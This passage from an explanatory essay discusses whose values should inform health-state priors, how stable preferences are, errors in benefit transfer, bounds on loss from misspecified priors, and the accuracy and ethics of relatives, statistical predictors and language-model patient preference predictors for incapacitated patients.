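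The British and Dutch agencies recommend using the public's values, while the Swedish benefits agency prefers patients', according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a 2019 study of back pain. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews the arguments in 82 articles. Supporters of patients' values argue that patients know what the condition is like. Supporters of the public's values reply that patients may have persuaded themselves that life is better than it is, that they have a stake in the result, and that taxpayers should decide how to spend public money.

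Helgesson and colleagues argue that the point about taxpayers is irrelevant to accuracy, because who should decide on spending is a separate question from how good or bad a condition is. They also doubt that patients distort their answers for gain, since patients would benefit from exaggerating how bad their condition is but tend to do the opposite. They lean towards patients' values, though not conclusively, and disclose that one of them had published a value set based on experience.

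Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what a health state is. If it is only how life feels to the patient, nobody else can correct the patient. If it also includes what the patient is able to do, a patient who no longer misses walking has still lost something, and an outsider may notice the loss more easily than the patient does.

The debate also mixes up two choices. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that whose values to use is a separate question from whether people value their own condition or a hypothetical one. Patients can value descriptions of hypothetical conditions, and members of the public can value their own current health.

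Helen's adviser has a different problem, because her own values count and the records only help to estimate them. When she makes the decision, she may resemble the public more than the clinic's patients. If she does, a prior learned from those patients would pull the estimate towards values that she doesn't hold yet and may never hold.

### Do people's utilities last?

A person's preferences may also differ from what they were a year ago. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions twice. But answers can change either because preferences have changed or because each answer contains error, and over a short interval error is the more likely reason.

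Moolla and colleagues expected preferences to hold steady over two weeks, but only 42% of participants chose the same aspect of health as most important both times. They also asked participants to place the worst health state relative to death. The correlation between a person's two placements was 0.12, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. If nobody's preferences changed, a single answer should get an estimated 12% of the weight and the population mean the other 88%. The group averages, however, were similar in both surveys.

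A small Lebanese study, *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, repeated standard gambles with 21 people after three to four weeks. The mean changed by only 0.009, and agreement between the two rounds was 0.67. The agreement figure probably overstates how stable each person's values are, because it pools several health states, and people rate a mild state above a severe one both times even if their exact values change.

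*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* reports that Duersch and colleagues found 85% of participants had consistent preferences about known risks over two months, but only 57% did about gambles with unknown odds. They attributed the inconsistency to people forgetting their earlier choices. If so, some of the consistency may also come from people remembering those choices.

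For longer periods, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of evidence. It combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Stability varied with the kind of measure, the subject (investment or drinking, for example) and the respondent's age, so no single rate of discounting older records will suit all of them. Risk preference is only one part of a utility function, and there is much less comparable evidence about preferences over health outcomes.

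An adviser can treat an old answer like an answer about a different outcome whose utility correlates with today's. In the earlier example, an answer of 0.40 lowered the estimate by 0.24, from 0.70 to 0.46. If a person's true utilities now and three years ago have a correlation of 0.8, the same answer from three years ago lowers today's estimate by 0.8 × 0.24, to 0.51. If the correlation is 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.58.

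### Carrying values from place to place

Environmental economists have measured what happens when analysts take a value estimated in one place and apply it to another, a practice called benefit transfer. Since 1993, a presidential order has required American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of regulations. Surveying residents about every river or wetland takes time and money, so analysts often use values from earlier studies, which are catalogued in databases such as the Environmental Valuation Reference Inventory. Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues also count using an old value for the same place as a transfer, through time.

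The simplest version, value transfer, uses one population's estimated value for another. If households near one river would pay $40 a year to clean it up, the analyst assumes that households near another river would pay the same for theirs. Function transfer instead reuses an equation that relates the value to income and other characteristics. If the equation makes the value proportional to the square root of income, and households near the second river earn 50% more, the transferred value is $40 × √1.5, or about $49.

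To test a transfer, researchers also survey the second place and compare the result with the transferred estimate. If households there would actually pay $60, the error is 33% for value transfer and 18% for function transfer. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. *Measurement, generalization, and publication* (Rosenberger and Stanley, 2006) reported a range from a few percentage points to 100% and more. Yet benefit transfer is the most common way to value the effects of American environmental rules, as Kaul and colleagues note.

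Part of the 39% comes from errors in the local survey rather than differences between places. If two places had identical values and each survey had a standard error of 20%, their results would still typically differ by about 19%.

Adjusting for income and other characteristics helps. Kaul and colleagues found that function transfers, which make these adjustments with an equation, had lower errors than value transfers, which copy a value from one place to another. They also found that combining several studies tends to reduce errors. Similarity between the two places matters when the analyst copies a value. But an equation can correct only for the characteristics it includes, and the effect of income may differ between places.

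A population prior is harder to transfer than these values because the adviser also relies on the original population's spread and correlations, and comparing two averages doesn't test whether those hold in the new population.

### A bound on the loss from a wrong prior

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a wrong prior can worsen a program's recommendations when it makes several in a row and learns from each reaction. One of their examples is a news site with a new reader, who may leave after a few articles.

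They study Thompson sampling, which draws one possible utility function at random from the current belief and recommends whatever is best under it. Let R be the expected total satisfaction over H recommendations. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{right prior}} - R_{\text{wrong prior}}\big| \le 2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B.$$

B is the largest possible difference in average satisfaction between a person's best and worst options. The total variation distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to any one event. If the records miss a group that makes up 5% of the population, and nobody else shares that group's utility functions, ε is 0.05.

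H is squared because the chance of a departure and the possible loss after it both grow with H. A program with the wrong prior may recommend something different at each step, and the chance that it has departed from what it would have done with the right prior grows to at most 2Hε. After that, it can lose up to B on each of the H recommendations.

The bound assumes that the new person comes from the population that the right prior describes, and that the program knows how noisy reactions are. It also covers other methods that choose by sampling from the belief, with a larger constant if they draw more samples. It doesn't cover every Bayesian program. For example, a tiny change in the prior could completely change the behaviour of a program that always recommended an option whenever the prior gave it any chance of being best.

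With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the loss on a single recommendation is at most 0.1. Over five recommendations the bound is 2.5 out of a possible 5, and over ten it is 10, the maximum possible loss. In Helen's example, the clinic's distribution and the correct one are 0.38 apart, so the bound gives no guarantee even for two recommendations. Even for short interactions, the bound is useful only when the prior is nearly right.

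A better proof wouldn't remove the H², because Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2. These examples require a very small ε and far more options than recommendations. The loss may be much smaller with real priors.

Over a long interaction, a person's reactions usually correct a wrong prior if the adviser asks questions and records every answer. But *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) points out that a wrong prior can have a lasting effect when it also determines what the program tries. If the news site's prior implies that readers hardly ever like long essays, the site rarely shows one and has little chance to discover a reader who would love them. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds that the standard long-run guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a broad prior,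 which ensures that the program tries every option enough.

### Correcting the prior

If the records include the characteristics that differ between the populations, the adviser can condition on them. In Helen's case, the adviser would learn from patients in their first months after diagnosis instead of from everyone at the clinic. Age and income are easier to obtain but usually explain much less of the difference in tastes.

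Reweighting changes how much each record counts. In the shop's file, a thrifty customer had a 20% chance of still being there and the others had an 80% chance. Counting each thrifty customer 1/0.2 = 5 times and each of the others 1/0.8 = 1.25 times restores the even split among newcomers. Reweighting also reduces precision, because 100 records with these weights are only as informative about an average as 64 equally weighted ones. The shop has to know the chances of staying, and if every customer of some kind left, the file has no records of that kind to reweight.

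When the adviser suspects a difference but doesn't know its direction, a wider prior gives the new person's answers more weight. Suppose the adviser thinks the mean for Helen's group could differ from the clinic's with a standard deviation of 0.20. The prior variance doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, so her first answer counts for 67% of the estimate instead of 50%. The chance of wrong advice after that answer falls from 69% to 55%. Widening the prior doesn't help before she answers, because the mean is still 0.80.

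A local sample can shift the prior mean. Suppose the adviser asks m newly diagnosed patients one question each. Under the same assumption about how far the groups might differ, the local average should get a weight of m/(m + 2). Ten patients bring the prior mean down to 0.63 on average, below the threshold of 0.65. But only 59% of such samples would give Helen the right advice before her first answer. With 40 patients, this rises to 83%. The local patients must resemble the people who will get the advice, so asking for volunteers could reintroduce a mismatch between the two groups.

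Estimating correlations takes data from far more people than estimating the mean. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a method for learning a Gaussian prior with correlations, and the number of earlier people it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of options, so twice as many options could require 16 times as many people. In their simulation with six options and ten recommendations per person, a program that learned both the mean and the covariance from 5,000 earlier people did about as well as one given the true prior. A program that learned only the mean levelled off well below that. An adviser with 40 local patients can re-estimate the mean but will have to take the covariance from the old records and hope that people differ from one another in similar ways in both populations.

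## May others' preferences stand in for a person who cannot be asked?

S, a 26-year-old woman, survives a cardiac arrest with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want it to continue. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) use this case in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* to ask how others should decide for someone who can no longer say what they want. If the prior about S's preferences is wrong, it will stay wrong, because she will never answer a question that could correct it.

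According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key treatment decision when they face one. Some, such as patients with delirium, lose this capacity only temporarily.

### Choosing as the patient would have chosen

Under the standard of substituted judgment, whoever decides for a patient should choose what she would have chosen if she were still able to. The main alternative is to choose what is in her best interests overall. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances?) and a moral claim (carrying out that decision is right). Data about other people can help answer the factual question but can't support the moral claim.

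The factual question can also mean either what the person would have chosen or what fits their deeper values. Suppose a man would have refused an intravenous drug only because he was terrified of needles. His refusal may conflict with everything else he cared about. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a prediction should aim at the patient's deeper values in such cases. But most tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a method that correctly predicted that this man's values favoured the drug would be marked wrong.

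### How accurately do relatives predict?

Researchers cannot check a guess against an unconscious patient's current wishes, so they ask people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in a hypothetical situation. Separately, they ask each person's surrogate, who would decide for them, to predict the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, with recovery unlikely, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

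Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. The review covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and discussing treatment preferences with the patient beforehand was not associated with greater accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

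Discussing a patient's wishes with them may make relatives feel surer about what the patient wants. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that after such discussions surrogates are less likely to say they don't know the patient's wishes, though their predictions may be no more accurate.

Surrogates sometimes predict a patient's preferences wrongly because they are pursuing another goal. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which family members predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

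The 68% should also be compared with the best possible score. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's own preferences about future medical decisions at only 60% to 80%. Suppose nobody changes their mind and everyone is equally prone to error. If 80% of people repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question, answers match people's real preferences 89% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. If only 60% do, the figure is 72%. Even someone who knew every patient's real preferences would therefore score between 72% and 89%. Kim raises the reliability problem as an objection to statistical predictors, but it applies equally to relatives, who may be closer to the best possible score than 68% suggests.

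### Forecasts from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a very crude rule. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate is at least 1%, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since many involved familiar situations such as a coma. Many also described the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", which the researchers had to translate into the rule's terms. Still, the rule was about as accurate as people who had often known the patient for decades, even though it used only the patient's prognosis.

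In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. A large, representative sample of the public would report which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, along with characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. A program would then use the correlations between characteristics and preferences to estimate how likely a particular patient is to want a treatment. This estimate is a population prior that depends on the person's characteristics, like those for London travellers, but the patient makes no later choices that could update it.

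Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle what to do. Let p be the probability that the patient would want treatment. Treating her has the higher expected utility if

$$p\,L_{\text{denied}} > (1-p)\,L_{\text{forced}},$$

where the first loss is that of a patient who wants treatment and doesn't get it, and the second is that of a patient who gets treatment she would have refused. If p is 25%, doctors should still treat her if being denied treatment is more than three times as bad as receiving it unwillingly. A survey that records only choices can't supply this ratio. Comparing the two losses between different people also requires a common scale, as it did for Carla and Dina.

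The personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 would be a large language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers. It would estimate what the patient prefers and how strongly. For S, it might find signs in her own writing that she would want nutrition to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have.

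### What the tests have found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first preference predictor based on machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

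That is only a small improvement on assuming that everyone wants resuscitation. In a different sample from the same survey, *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* reports that 65.2% wanted it. Only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged the chance that a 70-year-old would survive resuscitation outside a hospital and go home. Those who overestimated this chance were more likely to want resuscitation, so a predictor trained on such answers will reproduce the misunderstanding.

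In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between hypothetical treatments and had it predict others. It predicted about 70% correctly in two experiments. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, caution that such results came from people with similar preferences, so it is unclear whether the models can capture differences between patients.

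In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a small workshop study, 15 people in Singapore described their values to a system based on GPT-4o and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each scenario, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation, saw the system's recommendation and its reasons, and then said whether they agreed. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases, which is the source of a much-cited figure of 86.7%. But in nine of those 65 cases, the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so it correctly predicted only 56 of the 75 choices, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer for each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers in advance. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a prototype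 under development, cites the 86.7% without mentioning the nine cases in which participants had first chosen differently.

None of these systems learned from years of a patient's own writing, which was the idea in the 2024 proposal. In 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by a study outside medicine in which language models used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to predict their survey answers. The models agreed with the participants about 85% as often as the participants agreed with themselves two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so the models' accuracy was lower than 85%. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models' accuracy would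 be 68%, the same as relatives'.

Survey questions may also be too general for the decisions doctors face. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises current models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses intensive care after a severe brain injury as its example. In the workshop, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference as the scenarios changed. A person's general wish to be resuscitated is therefore weak evidence that they would want a particular operation with an uncertain prognosis.

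### Whose reasons are they?

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that even an accurate statistic about other people is the wrong kind of basis for the decision. On the strictest version of this view, a decision for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account, or would have. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, the predictor would forecast that he probably would too. The forecast would be the same if he had spent his whole life hoping to live as long as possible, because it does not depend on his values, and so even a correct forecast would not be correct because of them.

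Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient would want treatment helps his family to respect his wishes even if nobody knows his reasons. The objection also has less force in practice because relatives, despite their close acquaintance with a patient's reasons, misjudge what he would want about a third of the time. The reply works if respecting autonomy means giving people what they would have chosen, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks respect also depends on how others reach the decision.

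Mainz, another critic, points out that people care about how others make decisions for them as well as about which treatment they get. A competent person could write in an advance directive that doctors should follow a predictor, and they would then be carrying out her own decision. Another person could insist on her sister's judgement, even if it is less accurate. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, surveyed patients about their goals and found that no single goal had priority for a clear majority, so no default procedure can be defended as what nearly everyone wants.

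A personalised predictor partly meets the objection because it uses the patient's own words. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, the program cites a 1990 email in which John wrote that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family can read the email and ask whether John still felt that way 30 years later. But the email may not explain the prediction, since a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in it.

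*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for this approach. If John's files contain a clear statement about treatment, his family can use it without a predictor. If they contain nothing relevant, imitating his writing style won't reveal what he would have chosen. The best reply is that much of the evidence may lie between these extremes, in hints scattered through thousands of messages that no relative could read or remember. Nobody has yet established empirically whether such hints add up to a good prediction.

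### Groups and minorities

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for relatives. They feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. There is also something demeaning about deciding for a person based on her gender or ancestry when she may have spent her life rejecting what people expected of her group.

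Shalowitz and colleagues answer that using a predictor doesn't require assuming that all members of a group agree. The predictor uses only characteristics that the data link to treatment preferences, and gives each no more weight than the data support. But doctors must still choose one treatment for each patient. If they always follow the more likely preference, then among patients for whom its probability is 90%, the other 10% get the wrong treatment. In a survey the paper cites, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule based on this result would fail everyone in the remaining quarter. A prior can harm atypical people even when they answer questions, and these patients can't give answers that would correct it.

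Leaving group membership out of a predictor can make it less accurate for minorities. Suppose 75% of the majority community would refuse a treatment, but only 35% of a minority community would. A predictor that ignores community will predict refusal for everyone and be wrong about 65% of the minority. A predictor that uses community will predict acceptance for the minority and be wrong about 35% of them. A designer who objects to sorting people by community must therefore accept more unwanted decisions within the minority.

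Including the characteristic helps only if enough members of the group took the survey. With 30 respondents from the minority community, the 95% interval around 35% runs from about 18% to 52%, which is too wide to show which choice is more common. With 300, it runs from about 30% to 40%. Researchers can recruit extra people from small groups, but they have to know in advance which groups differ. A daughter may know that her father differs from his community, but surrogates also make mistakes, and there is little evidence on whether they make fewer for unusual patients.

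### Deciding or informing

Shalowitz and colleagues describe three ways to use a prediction of a patient's preferences. It could inform the relatives who decide, replace them as decision-makers, or do whichever of these the patient chose in advance. Rid and Wendler proposed using it mainly to inform relatives and doctors as they decide together, and Earp and colleagues want the personalised version used the same way.

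The case for letting the prediction decide is that relatives who are less accurate than the predictor will, on average, make the result worse when they overrule it. It could also spare relatives a decision that many find agonising. The argument is strongest for patients who have nobody to decide for them. In the Singapore workshops, six of the 15 participants couldn't name a person they would trust to do so, and for such patients the alternative to a prediction may be a guardian who has never met them.

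The argument for having a predictor inform surrogates rather than replace them is that relatives may know something that isn't in the data, such as what the patient said last week, and that someone should be answerable for the decision. Of the 26 surrogates interviewed, 21 supported using predictors, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

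A simple calculation shows what information from a predictor could add. Let a relative be right 68% of the time and a predictor 70% of the time, with independent errors, on a yes-or-no choice:

| | Share of cases | Relative is right | Predictor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| They disagree | 43% | 48% | 52% |

When the relative and the predictor agree, the family should be reassured, though less than the table suggests, since both tend to be wrong about the same unusual patients. When they disagree, choosing between them is little better than chance. If the family always follows the predictor, accuracy is 70%, no higher than without the relative. Accuracy can improve further only if disagreement prompts the family to look for more evidence, such as an old letter or a friend's recollection.

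Critics doubt that families would respond in this way. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families facing a painful choice will find it hard to resist a number that looks like the answer. Others expect that relatives who disagree with the prediction will feel they must prove their case, and that doctors will rely on it instead of talking to relatives. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to see the prediction, unless the patient had wanted them to use it, and that counsellors could present it as one piece of evidence. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might prompt a relative to notice that her own needs or finances are influencing her.

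The workshop study gives the critics some support. The system's recommendation differed from the participant's own choice in 19 cases, and in nine of them the participant then agreed with the system. Participants presumably knew their own wishes better than any relative would. Some may have found the reasons persuasive on reflection, and others may only have been polite, so the result doesn't show that they were misled. But a relative who is less certain and under more stress may well give way more often, and a hospital that counted giving way as agreement would overestimate the predictor's accuracy.

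### When the person can still answer

Many patients could be asked about resuscitation when they enter hospital, but doctors may avoid the subject because it is upsetting and takes time. Suppose 65% of patients want resuscitation. A hospital that assumes they all do is wrong for 35% of them. If it asks, and the answers match patients' real preferences 89% of the time, it is wrong for 11%. If one patient in 500 has a cardiac arrest, asking prevents one wrong decision for about every 2,100 conversations. Asking is worthwhile if a wrong decision is more than 2,100 times as bad as the discomfort of one conversation, which is plausible when the result could be an unwanted death or months of unwanted dependence. For a choice between two similar painkillers, by the same calculation, it would often be better to assume than to ask.

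A doctor who asks patients whether they want resuscitation has to explain the likely outcomes. Otherwise, the wish they express may be based on a mistake. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* notes that fewer than 20% of patients survive a cardiac arrest in hospital, that about 40% of the survivors have neurological damage, and that patients often overestimate the benefits of resuscitation.

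A capable patient's answer is a decision as well as evidence of her preferences. An adviser can shrink a stated utility towards the population mean, but a doctor can't override a refusal because most similar patients would have accepted the operation. The doctor can check that the patient has understood, but the choice is the patient's. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* allows software to suggest priorities or prompt questions, but not to replace a patient's current account of what she wants if she can take part.

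Predictions could still help people state their preferences while they are able to. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a personalised predictor fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. This might persuade more people to complete one, and it would let them check predictions that nobody could check once they could no longer be asked. The draft could also influence their answers, as the recommendations may have done in the workshops. Asking people to record their own choices before they see the draft, as Sim and colleagues did, would at least show where the two differ.
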